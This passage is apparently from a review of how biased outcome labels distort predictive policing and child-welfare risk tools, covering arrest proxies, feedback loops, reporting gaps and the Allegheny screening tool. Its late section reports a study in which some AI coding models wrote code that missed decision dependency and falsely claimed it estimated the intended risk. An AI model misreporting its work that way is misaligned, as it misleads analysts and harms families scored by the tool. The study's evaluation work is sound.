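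*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) gives an example of a deployed place-based system, a model that West Midlands Police in England use to predict knife crime. It also names PredPol, later called Geolitica, the American product that most research on the subject focuses on.

The two families are usually trained on different records. A recidivism score needs a record that names the offender, which for most offences means an arrest. A map needs only a place and a time, so it can include crimes for which the police never found a suspect. Researchers divide these into reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, and discovered incidents, which officers come across themselves. Burglary is nearly always a reported incident, and drug possession a discovered one.

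The best-known dispute about a recidivism score concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly marked Black people as high risk more often than White people. Defenders of the tool replied that Black and White defendants with equal scores went on to reoffend at similar rates. Researchers later proved that a score generally cannot satisfy both standards when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ. Both sides, however, counted a new arrest as reoffending, so in the two districts above a score could meet either standard and still reflect differences in policing rather than in conduct.

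Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a similar point about the criticism that constraining a model to treat racial groups alike makes it less accurate and so endangers the public. If the outcome used to count errors is itself biased, the lost accuracy may be accuracy in predicting arrests. But they go too far in saying that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, because victims of violent crime also describe their attackers in surveys.

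### Violent crime

Many researchers accept that arrests are a poor guide to minor offences but trust them for violence. One called them "the most unbiased criterion" available, and in 2018 the criminologists Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded that they could be an almost racially unbiased proxy for offending. Three arguments support this view. The racial make-up of the violent offenders victims describe roughly matches that of the people arrested. Studies of crimes known to the police had found that officers were, if anything, less likely to arrest Black offenders than White ones. Officers also have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a stabbing than for cannabis possession.

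Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this with the National Incident-Based Reporting System, in which American police forces describe each crime they know of, whether or not they arrest anyone. They selected incidents from 2007 to 2016 in 16 states with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, and calculated how often an incident led to an arrest.

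| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

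The police arrested White offenders more often for every offence, with a wide gap for robbery and assault and a small one for rape and murder. For these crimes, the racial difference is the opposite of the one people usually fear in arrest data.

Much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Within each city, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51 per cent of the state's incidents with a Black offender and only 5 per cent of those with a White one, so its low arrest rate mainly reduced the state figure for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect on Michigan's figures.

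The researchers offer two explanations for why police forces with more Black offenders make fewer arrests, and both may be partly right. Forces may put less effort into crimes against Black people, who are the victims in most assaults by Black offenders. Or residents may be less willing to help police who have treated them badly. Differences in how forces record crimes could also account for some of the pattern.

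Fogliato and colleagues then fitted a regression that controlled for weapons, injuries, the relationship between victim and offender, the police force and other circumstances. The odds of arrest for robbery were still about 27 per cent higher for White offenders. The difference was close to zero for assault and not statistically significant for rape and murder. These estimates changed, sometimes in sign, when the team refitted the model on different kinds of incident, so a single number for "the effect of race on arrest" would be misleading.

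For someone building a recidivism score, differences in arrest rates by place and type of crime matter more than the average racial gap. Suppose that 10 per cent of people on release in both Memphis and Nashville commit a simple assault that the police hear about. At the arrest rates above, the labels would show 2.6 per cent reoffending in Memphis and 5.4 per cent in Nashville, the same problem as in the two invented districts but with real arrest rates. A statewide model would tend to underestimate risk in Memphis. Arrest rates also vary by crime. On average, the police made an arrest in 29 per cent of known rapes but 63 per cent of known aggravated assaults. A person likely to commit rape would therefore get a lower score than someone equally likely to commit an aggravated assault, and a judge might release him because of it.

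A partial defence of arrest labels is that recidivism scores predict only whether someone is arrested at least once, and people who offend often are likely to be arrested eventually. If a person commits five offences and each carries an independent 20 per cent chance of arrest, the chance of at least one arrest is $1-0.8^5$, or 67 per cent. In the second district, where the chance is 40 per cent per offence, it is 92 per cent. That is 1.4 times the first district's figure, compared with double for a single offence. However, Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that the most frequent offenders are less likely to be caught for any one crime, so the label probably improves more slowly than this as offences accumulate.

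Police files also omit crimes that nobody reported. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) accounts for these with the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a sample of Americans about crimes against them and whether the police found out. The paper uses the survey to estimate the chance that a crime with given characteristics becomes known to the police, then weights each crime in the police files by one divided by that chance. A robbery with a 50 per cent chance of becoming known to the police counts as two robberies, to account for one missing from the files.

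The police learned of about half of violent crimes and made an arrest in about a fifth. They knew of an estimated 44 per cent of crimes by White offenders and made an arrest in 49 per cent of those, or roughly 21 per cent of all such crimes. For Black offenders, they knew of 48 per cent and made an arrest in 37 per cent of those, or about 17 per cent of the total. The standard errors on these overall rates are 7 and 5 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. After the researchers allowed for the circumstances of each crime, only robbery showed a clear racial difference, and White offenders were again more likely to be arrested.

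These data therefore support a weak form of the older claim, which is that violent-crime arrests do not exaggerate offending by Black people relative to White people. But a proxy that is nearly balanced between two races on average can still be badly wrong about people in one city or people who commit one kind of crime. The data are also limited because most Hispanic people appear in them as White, the 16 states in the first study leave out California, New York and Texas, and neither study could identify wrongful arrests.

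### Drug crime in Oakland

People don't report their own drug possession to the police, so a drug record usually begins when an officer decides to look for drugs. The 2021 study cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police find mostly through patrols and stops.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined what a predictive model would do with such records. To avoid relying on police data for drug use, they built a synthetic population that matched the demographics of Oakland, California, and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each grid square used drugs. The estimated rate was fairly even across the city, but police records from 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as in areas outside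 them.

They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug-crime records. It borrows from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. For grid square $n$, the expected rate of crime at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_n(t)=\mu_n+\sum_{t_n^i<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_n^i)}$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the square's background rate and each $t_n^i$ is the time of an earlier recorded crime there. A new record immediately raises the rate by $\theta\omega$, and the effect fades at speed $\omega$. Over time each record adds $\theta$ expected crimes to the forecast. The formula has no input for race or income, or for how long officers spent in the square before they found something.

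For each day of 2011, Lum and Isaac noted which squares the algorithm would have flagged for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, though the survey showed roughly equal drug use. The algorithm had learned where the police had previously recorded drug crime, and this stage involved no feedback.

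Critics raised three objections, which Lum answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The first was that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests. Lum replied that the Oakland data were also crime reports and included incidents with no arrest. The second was that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live is the wrong comparison. This objection has some merit, but about 65 per cent of the incidents involved possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes. Users would have to travel a great deal to turn an even pattern into a 200-fold difference.

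The third objection was that PredPol did not predict drug crime. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said it left out drug crimes because they can be "selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". The company thus accepted that drug crime records can reflect police choices, but denied that this problem applied to its product. Lum answered that the simulation was about what happens when any model learns from such data. In 2016 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, was running a contest that asked entrants to forecast drug crime from police data.

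### How patrols feed the next forecast

In a second experiment, Lum and Isaac let patrols affect the records. Whenever the algorithm flagged a square, they increased the number of crimes police observed there by 20 per cent and added the extra crimes to the data for later days. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the predicted rate in flagged squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere, because the model's own forecasts had produced some of its data.

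Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used an urn of coloured balls to show mathematically why this happens. Their model has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. Red balls stand for crimes on record in A and black balls for those in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the forecast for A and A's share of future patrols.

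Suppose first that crime is equally common in both places. The share of red balls in the urn settles at a random value rather than drifting towards half. That value is drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the balls the urn began with. If it began with one of each, every final split is equally likely. If past policing meant that it began with 90 red and 10 black, it will probably end near 90 per cent red, because the officer never collects the evidence that would correct the starting records.

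Now let a visit to A turn up a crime with probability $\lambda_A=0.10$ and a visit to B with probability $\lambda_B=0.11$. If the urn holds $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls, the chance that the next added ball is black is

$$\frac{n_B\lambda_B}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}$$

From an even start, the chance that the next ball added is black is 52.4 per cent, which is exactly B's share of the crime. But once 52.4 per cent of the balls are black, the officer also visits B more often, and the chance rises to 54.8 per cent. When the share of black balls reaches 54.8 per cent, the chance rises to 57.1 per cent. B's extra crime affects the urn twice, through where the officer patrols and through what the officer finds there. Ensign and colleagues proved that B ends up with every patrol, although it has only a tenth more crime than A.

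This result describes the long run. For the expected share of black balls to go from 50 to 90 per cent in this example, the number of balls would have to grow more than ten-billion-fold, which no police force will see. The loop runs faster when the gap in crime is wider. It also runs faster when the model discards old records, because each new record then makes up a larger share of those that remain.

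The researchers used Oakland figures to simulate an urn in which each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round. The urn started with 609 and 379 balls for the two areas with the most recorded drug crime. If patrols were allocated in proportion to estimated drug use, the first area would receive 56.7 per cent of them. Within 1,000 days, almost all the simulated patrols were going there.

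Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they arrive from both neighbourhoods wherever the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both follow the true crime rates, the equation in the paper for A's long-run share $x$ reduces to

$$x=\frac{\lambda_A(1+x)}{\lambda_A(1+x)+\lambda_B(2-x)}$$

With the Oakland rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, $x$ is 59.9 per cent, about three points above the correct share of 56.7. With discovered crime alone, nearly all patrols went to one area. Ensign and colleagues are right that reports do not remove the bias completely, but on their own assumptions a force that relies heavily on reports faces much less risk of runaway feedback.

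They correct for this by discarding records in proportion to patrols. They draw a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and add the new ball only if the second has a different colour from the first. Suppose crime is equally common in A and B, patrols go to A on 900 days and B on 100, and one visit in ten finds a crime. The police then have 90 records from A and 10 from B. The rule keeps a tenth of A's records and nine tenths of B's, which leaves nine of each. A force could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from areas that officers visit more often, as survey statisticians do when they have sampled some groups more heavily than others.

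An agency can apply the rule to its data before feeding them into the software, so it does not need access to the vendor's code. When the researchers filtered discovered incidents this way in a simulation of PredPol, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. In the example above, the rule discards 82 of the 100 records. It also requires a log of where officers have been, which a force may not keep.

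More seriously, the correction accounts only for the number of visits. In the invented example, the second district had twice the arrest rate of the first. The correction removes that difference if it arises because officers visit the second district twice as often, but leaves all of it in place if they visit both equally and make arrests in the second where they would give warnings in the first. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail when discovered crime does not follow true crime.

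### Reported crime and the Los Angeles trial

Vendors replied that their products did not work like the urn. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that PredPol said it used neither arrests nor drug offences, and that the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, said they relied on victims' reports of property and violent crime. Vendors also argued that patrols deter crime, so more policing need not produce more records. In a trial in Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in places where a model had predicted a temporary flare-up. Police made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so a feedback loop based on arrests could hardly have started there. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a fall in crime.

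The most direct test of racial bias comes from Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a randomised trial that ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers got a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst chose them on others, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

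The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days ($p=0.70$). Total arrests were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions and slightly lower on algorithm days in the third. Inside the boxes, however, there were roughly twice as many arrests on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to better forecasts, since the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar under both methods in two divisions. In the third, they were lower on algorithm days, at 8.5 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent on analyst days.

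This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make the ethnic pattern of arrests much worse than analysts did. The Markup (2021) attributes this point to PredPol's founders, and Akpinar and colleagues note the researchers' ties to the company. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, the trial cannot show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts used for comparison worked with the same department's records and officers. They add that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and that pessimism may be warranted if a model is used to predict arrests or crimes over which police have discretion.

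The doubling of arrests inside the boxes could not affect the next day's boxes, because PredPol's burglary forecasts did not use those arrests. But an arrest goes on the person's criminal history, and a court's recidivism score may later use it as an input or a label. A map trained only on victims' reports can therefore change the data used by a model that scores people, especially the data on those who live or spend time in its boxes.

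### Who reports a crime

Reported crime can also be decomposed. A recorded burglary requires a burglary, a victim who tells the police and an officer who writes it down. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research on Kensington in which middle-class residents were likely to report crimes and have them recorded. The police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report at all. These two causes leave gaps that look the same in the database but would need different remedies.

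In the United States, victims reported 63 per cent of robberies to the police but only 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults, according to the 2018 government figures that Akpinar and colleagues cite. In one study, victims reported 44 per cent of assaults in which both the victim and the attacker were Black, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial combinations. Reported crime may therefore not always understate crime in poor or minority neighbourhoods.

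To find out how much this could distort a map, Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 people whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. Reporting rates in the city's 19 districts ranged from 13 to 33 per cent. The researchers matched the simulation to the survey, deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 cells with the most predicted crime, each one square kilometre, which together covered about 5.7 per cent of the city. The data included no arrests, and patrols had no effect on crime or reporting, so any error came from victims not reporting crimes.

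Usaquén had the city's highest victimisation rate, at 18 per cent, and its lowest reporting rate, at 13 per cent. The model predicted only a fifth as many hot spots there as it should have. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28 per cent of crimes, it predicted 26 per cent too many. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, a cell needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model selected it. Police who followed the map would have neglected people who were already getting little help from them. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes, produced similar errors.

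These figures come from simulated crimes in a city where reporting is much lower than in the United States, so the error may not be the same size there. Other simulations leave the problem out. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which covers Baltimore, applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood and lists this among its limitations.

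An obvious correction is to divide each district's forecast by its reporting rate. In Bogotá, this brought the number of hot spots per district close to the right figure but often put them in the wrong cells. Dividing by Usaquén's rate of 0.13 scales up every cell in the district by the same factor, including cells where chance or local habit had produced more reports than usual. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) more modestly uses crime records to find similar areas, so that an auditor can look for places whose reports differ from those of areas like them. It cautions that this difference is not an estimate of missing crime. To correct the Bogotá map cell by cell, the city would need a representative survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

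## Foster care placement as the target: outcomes shaped by earlier decisions

A child welfare agency has far more control over its model's labels than a court does, since courts do not make the arrests that recidivism scores predict. The agency decides whether to investigate a family, what help to offer and whether to ask a judge to remove a child, and it may then train a model on the removals. The best documented example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016.

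### From a phone call to a score

A case starts when someone, such as a teacher, doctor or neighbour, reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a paper from the county's human services department, screeners check the caller's account against official data, add other household members and look everyone up in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from many public services. They then run the model.

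The score makes no difference when a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, because Pennsylvania law requires the county to start an investigation within 24 hours. These cases made up 17 per cent of reports in 2015. The other reports mostly allege less severe neglect. A screener and a supervisor can "screen in" such a report, which opens an investigation, or "screen out" the report, sometimes after a short visit. Staff screened out 52 per cent of these calls between 2010 and 2016, according to *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017), the developers' account of the first version.

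The model estimates the probability of removal for each child on the report. The developers converted these probabilities into scores by dividing past cases into 20 groups of equal size, so a score of 20 means that the child's probability is in the top 5 per cent. The county removes fewer than half of the children with that score, so a 20 does not mean that removal is more likely than not.

Screeners see the highest score in the household, or a label based on it, rather than a score for each child. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 per cent of children. If the scores of three siblings were independent, the chance that at least one of them reached 18 would be $1-0.85^3$, or 39 per cent. Siblings share parents and an address, so the real figure is lower, but using the highest score still raises the scores that screeners see. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues,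 2019), which describes the second version, gives the share of reports in the "high-risk protocol" as 24 per cent. The protocol applies when the highest score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. The default is then to investigate, and a supervisor who disagrees has to explain why in writing.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group audited the tool using the county's own data. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* reports that scores for individual children were spread fairly evenly by race except at the two ends of the scale. Under the household rule, 33 per cent of Black households and 20 per cent of other households counted as high risk, and the number of children per household did not explain the difference. The report gives the example of an imaginary family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. If someone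 calls about the five-year-old, the county investigates by default because of the teenager's score.

Using the maximum is reasonable in one respect, because staff have to assess every child on a report and told the developers that it is somewhat arbitrary which child the database lists as the victim. But the developers measured the model's accuracy for individual children, while the county uses it for whole households. When the auditors measured accuracy by household, they sometimes found more false alarms and larger racial differences in accuracy. The county had not responded to the auditors' two requests for comment when they published.

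### Why the developers chose removal

The county wants to prevent serious harm, so the developers first considered deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment as the target. They found only 21 children for whom a call had come in more than 50 days before such an event. Staff had screened out 10 of those calls, which shows why the county wanted help, but 21 cases are too few to fit a model with hundreds of inputs. The developers next considered confirmed maltreatment, but the county had no very meaningful definition of a confirmed case for the reports over which screeners have discretion.

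That left two events that the county's database did record: another call about the same child, known as a re-referral, and placement in foster care, each within two years. Version 1 had one model that predicted re-referral, trained on children the county had screened out, and another that predicted placement, trained on children it had screened in. The screener saw the higher of the two scores.

Version 2, which replaced it in late 2018, dropped re-referral, changed several input fields, and kept court-ordered placement outside the home within two years as the target. Vaithianathan and colleagues explained in 2019 that a high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute, in which one parent keeps calling about the other. Calls are also the step at which Black children are most over-represented, so a model that predicts calls will tend to give these children higher scores. Screeners said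 that the cases the re-referral model ranked highly seemed less in need of investigation. When the team compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to the placement model.

These are good reasons, and few agencies have explained a choice of target so openly. But they are mostly reasons for rejecting re-referral, and placement was chosen partly because no other option remained. *Understanding the mechanism of racial bias in predictive risk models* (Dinh, 2021), a dissertation that Vaithianathan co-supervised, describes a similar choice for a related tool that scores newborn babies. The tool's designers tried referrals, opened cases, all removals and removals for physical abuse. They had no usable data on abuse itself, and about 6 children in 1,000 died, compared with 18 in 1,000 whom the agency removed. They settled on removal by the age of three,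 partly because the model predicted it more accurately. The developer in the invented housing office also chose closure based on how well a model could predict each field.

### Removal and injury

In both reports, the Allegheny developers acknowledged that a model trained on removals may predict how the child protection system will respond to a family rather than how much danger the child is in. To test this, they linked the scores to records of visits to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most of the county's children. Child welfare staff do not create hospital records, so an association between high scores and injuries would be evidence that the score measures something besides how the agency tends to respond.

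In the first comparison, children whose highest score was 20 were 17 times as likely as those whose highest score was 1 to have visited the hospital because of a physical assault, but only 1.4 times as likely to have visited because of an accidental fall. A measure of danger at home should show this pattern, but the comparison did not account for whether the score or the visit came first. An assault that brings a child to hospital can also lead to the call that produces the high score. When the developers looked only at scores from the two years before the visit, the average was 15.0 for children with assault injuries and 12.0 for those who had fallen.

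For Version 2, the researchers calculated odds ratios comparing high-risk children with the rest for each kind of visit after a report. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and for uncommon events a ratio of 1.73 means roughly a 73 per cent higher chance.

| Hospital visit after a report (odds ratio, high-risk against other reports) | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
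| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The cancer row is a placebo test. Neglect does not give children cancer, so if the score picks out only danger at home, it should be unrelated to cancer. The table does not support the word "only" in Vaithianathan and colleagues' conclusion that the tool was accurately identifying children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only". Over all children, the cancer ratio of 1.23 was not statistically significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.95 to 1.61, is wide enough to include the ratio for abusive injuries. Among non-Black children, the cancer ratio of 1.68 was statistically significant, with an interval from 1.16 to 2.43, and was slightly higher than the ratio for abusive injuries.

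The cancer placebo test failed for children who are not Black, the group in which the score seemed to work best. This may be chance, since few children get cancer and the developers tested several groups. Or high-scoring families in this group may use this hospital more, or have children in poorer health generally. If heavier use of the hospital explained the entire cancer result and raised injury visits by the same factor, the injury ratio for these children would fall from 1.89 to about 1.13, though nobody knows whether that adjustment is right.

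In the hospital data, a high score was also a weaker sign of later injury for Black children than for others. One possible explanation is that the agency removes Black children at lower levels of danger, so their labels depend less on harm and more on the agency's decisions. Some evidence from elsewhere supports this. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, cite a Michigan study in which calls about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They also cite research suggesting that doctors more readily report possible abuse in Black children and more often overlook it in white children. A hospital's "abusive injury" code may therefore be a biased label too.

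The evidence shows that removal and harm are related, which many agencies cannot show for their targets and the outcomes they care about. However, the invented housing office also found a positive correlation between closure and repair, and the evidence on removal does not show how closely it is related to harm or whether another target would be better.

The county's public description no longer makes this distinction. In 2026 Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page states that the score "estimates the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". The 2019 report had already described the target as safety issues serious enough to lead to a court-ordered placement, but that wording at least mentions the placement. "Harm" omits it, although some children suffer for years without anyone removing them, and a court may remove a child who would have been safe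 at home. A parent who reads that the county expects harm to their child would reasonably think that someone had measured harm.

The renaming also hides a difficulty with checking the tool. The ACLU's auditors ask what an "error" means when the model predicts the agency's own future action and the score helps to bring that action about. They found that dropping every field about juvenile probation lowered the usual measure of accuracy only from 0.739 to 0.737. This measure is the chance that a child whom the agency later removed scores higher than one it did not. Those fields marked 27 per cent of reports about Black households and 9 per cent of the others. The county could not use accuracy at predicting removal to decide whether to keep them.

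### The risk if nobody investigates

Even if the county could record harm perfectly, what happened to each child would still depend partly on whether the county investigated. This problem in the data is called decision dependency, which means that an earlier agency decision helps cause the recorded outcome.

Let $T=1$ if the county investigates and $T=0$ if it screens the call out. Each child has two possible outcomes, $Y(1)$ with an investigation and $Y(0)$ without one, and the database can only ever contain one of them. A model fitted to all past calls estimates the mixture

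$$E[Y\mid X]=P(T=1\mid X)\,E[Y\mid X,T=1]+P(T=0\mid X)\,E[Y\mid X,T=0]$$

A screener deciding whether to act on a call needs a different estimate, the risk to the child if the county does nothing, or $E[Y(0)\mid X]$. In 2017 the developers called this "latent" risk and wrote that to model it they would need data on children whom the county had left alone after the first call. They noted that no such dataset exists because about half of the referred children had been investigated.

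In an invented example, a county has 100 families in a short crisis, such as an eviction, and 100 with a long history of contact with the agency. An investigator's visit usually brings effective help to the families in crisis, but another visit changes nothing for those with a long history. In the past, the county investigated 80 per cent of the families in crisis.

| Families (invented figures) | Harm if screened out | Harm if investigated | Score from all past calls | Score from investigated calls only |
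|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in a short crisis | 30% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 100 with a long history | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Both models rank the families with a long history as more dangerous. If the county can investigate only 100 families and follows the scores, 45 children will suffer harm. Of these, 15 are in the investigated families and would have been harmed anyway, and 30 are in the families in crisis, which the county screened out. If it investigates the families in crisis instead, the total falls to 20. The children whom investigations used to protect look safe in the records because of that protection, and following the scores would remove it.

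The county's research data had 82,211 records, each for one child on one report. The developers trained and tested Version 2 on the 45,801 records in which the county had screened the child in, so the model estimates the chance of removal after an investigation. If an investigator arranged drug treatment or childcare and the family stayed together, the child is labeled "not placed", the same label as a child who was never in danger.

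The developers defended placement as the target by arguing that if many removals are inevitable, a good screening system will have a high removal rate among the families it investigates. This holds for families whose outcome the visit doesn't change, such as those with a long history. But it would mean sending investigators where they change least, unless removing a child earlier is itself protective. In that case, placement is the agency's remedy, yet the model uses it as the measure of harm.

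The re-referral model, which the developers dropped in Version 2, was more relevant to the screener's question. It was trained on children whom the county had screened out, so it estimated something about what happens when nobody investigates. But re-referral was a poor proxy for harm. The developers kept the placement model, whose target was a better proxy but was measured among children whom the county had screened in.

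Zhang and Coston, who study this problem in experiments with language models, describe three ways to estimate $E[Y(0)\mid X]$ from ordinary records. The first is to train only on screened-out cases. The second is to train on all cases with the past decision as an input, then set that input to "screened out" when making predictions. The third is to give each screened-out case a weight of $1/P(T=0\mid X)$ and each screened-in case a weight of zero, which is similar to the weighting Fogliato and colleagues used for unreported crimes.

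All three need the same assumptions, most of which are hard to meet at a hotline. The first is consistency, which means that the outcome recorded for a screened-out child is the one that follows from screening that child out. This is doubtful if "screened out" sometimes includes a home visit. Another is that investigating one family does not affect other families' outcomes, which may be false when investigators have too many cases.

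The hardest assumption to defend is conditional ignorability, which requires that, among children with identical values in every input field, the decision to investigate be unrelated to what would have happened without an investigation. Two families may have the same records, but a caller may report that a child in one of them is sleeping in a car. If the screener investigates that family and screens out the other, a model trained on screened-out cases learns only from the safer family. Version 2 uses the allegation as an input, unlike Version 1, which helps, but an allegation code cannot record everything that a screener hears.

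The remaining assumption, called overlap, is that the county has screened out at least some families of every kind. The county has never screened out reports that the law requires it to investigate, so the assumption fails for those. The old data met it fairly well for the rest. Even in the riskiest group under Version 1, which held about a quarter of reports, staff had been screening out 25 per cent. Making investigation the default for that group reduces this share, so the more closely staff follow the tool, the less the new records can show about what would happen without an investigation.

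Even a perfect correction would not make placement a measure of harm. Within two years, 5 per cent of the children the county screened out entered foster care, compared with 13 per cent of those it screened in. A screened-out child normally enters foster care only if someone calls again. A model of placement among these children would therefore miss those nobody reported again.

### AI models that write the prediction code

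Agencies increasingly have access to AI models that can write such a program in a minute. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 of these models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, deal with decision dependency. They tested six in August 2026 and five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in September. Each model received a description of a dataset, ten sample rows and a request for code. The child welfare records were synthetic but matched Allegheny's screening rate and the average re-referral risk of screened-out children. The recorded outcome was re-referral within six months, and the researchers wanted to predict the risk of re-referral if the county screened out the call.

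The request had seven versions, which gave different amounts of guidance. The researchers ran each version 30 times with each model on each of four datasets (two for child welfare, one for health care and one for job training) and collected 9,240 responses. A response passed if its code used one of the three methods above.

| Guidance in the request (child welfare) | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
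|---|---|---|
| None beyond the setting and the data | 0% | 23% |
| Plain account of how investigations affect outcomes and how staff will use the score | 51% | 100% |
| Instruction to train on screened-out cases, with the reason | 99% | 100% |
| Target, assumption and method all stated | 99% | 100% |

Without guidance, the earlier models never handled the problem, and the newer ones did so in 34 of 150 attempts, 24 of them by Opus 5.5. Full instructions brought both groups to 99 or 100 per cent across the three settings, though a few plain sentences about the hotline were enough for the newer models.

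The request without guidance never stated which risk the researchers wanted, so a model that predicted the recorded outcome arguably met the request. The written explanations give this argument some support. In 86 of the 150 unguided responses, the newer models described the problem but did not fix it in the code, and 63 of these stated plainly that the code did not estimate risk without an investigation. Those 63 and the 34 that fixed the problem make up about two thirds of the responses. But a developer who doesn't read the warning, and only runs the code and checks its accuracy on held-out records, will see nothing wrong.

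Responses that described the right target but gave code that estimated something else are more troubling. When the earlier models were given a plain account of the setting, 8 per cent of their responses across all three settings contained misleading claims, nearly always that the code estimated the intended risk when it did not. For the newer models, the figure was 0.15 per cent.

Without guidance, the newer models passed 78 per cent of the time on job training and 2 per cent on health care. The job training data come from a famous study in the literature on causal effects, and Zhang and Coston suspect the models learned the right approach from that literature. An agency with an unusual dataset will probably get results closer to the health care figure.

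The models' responses seldom included the assumptions that the correction depends on. When the researchers told the models to train on screened-out cases, 36 per cent of the newer models' child welfare responses included any of the necessary assumptions, compared with 4 per cent for the earlier models. Over half of the newer models' responses that did so came from Opus 5.5. An analyst who did not already know about the child sleeping in a car would usually not have learned from the response why such a case matters.

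The researchers had another AI model grade the code instead of running it, and its verdicts matched one author's in 104 of 105 checks on the newer models. They chose decision dependency partly because it has a definite fix, unlike a poor proxy, so these results do not show whether an AI model would question re-referral as a measure of harm. The human developers' design for Version 2 would also fail by the study's standard, because it trains on screened-in cases.

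### What happened when agencies used the scores

A model with a flawed target can still improve on the decisions staff made without it. The strongest evidence for this comes from a randomised trial of a related tool in one of Colorado's largest counties. The tool also predicts removal within two years and gives scores from 1 to 20. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports the trial, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022, covered 4,681 children, and randomised by household whether the team screening a report could see the score. The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, so the findings do not depend on the field that the model predicts.

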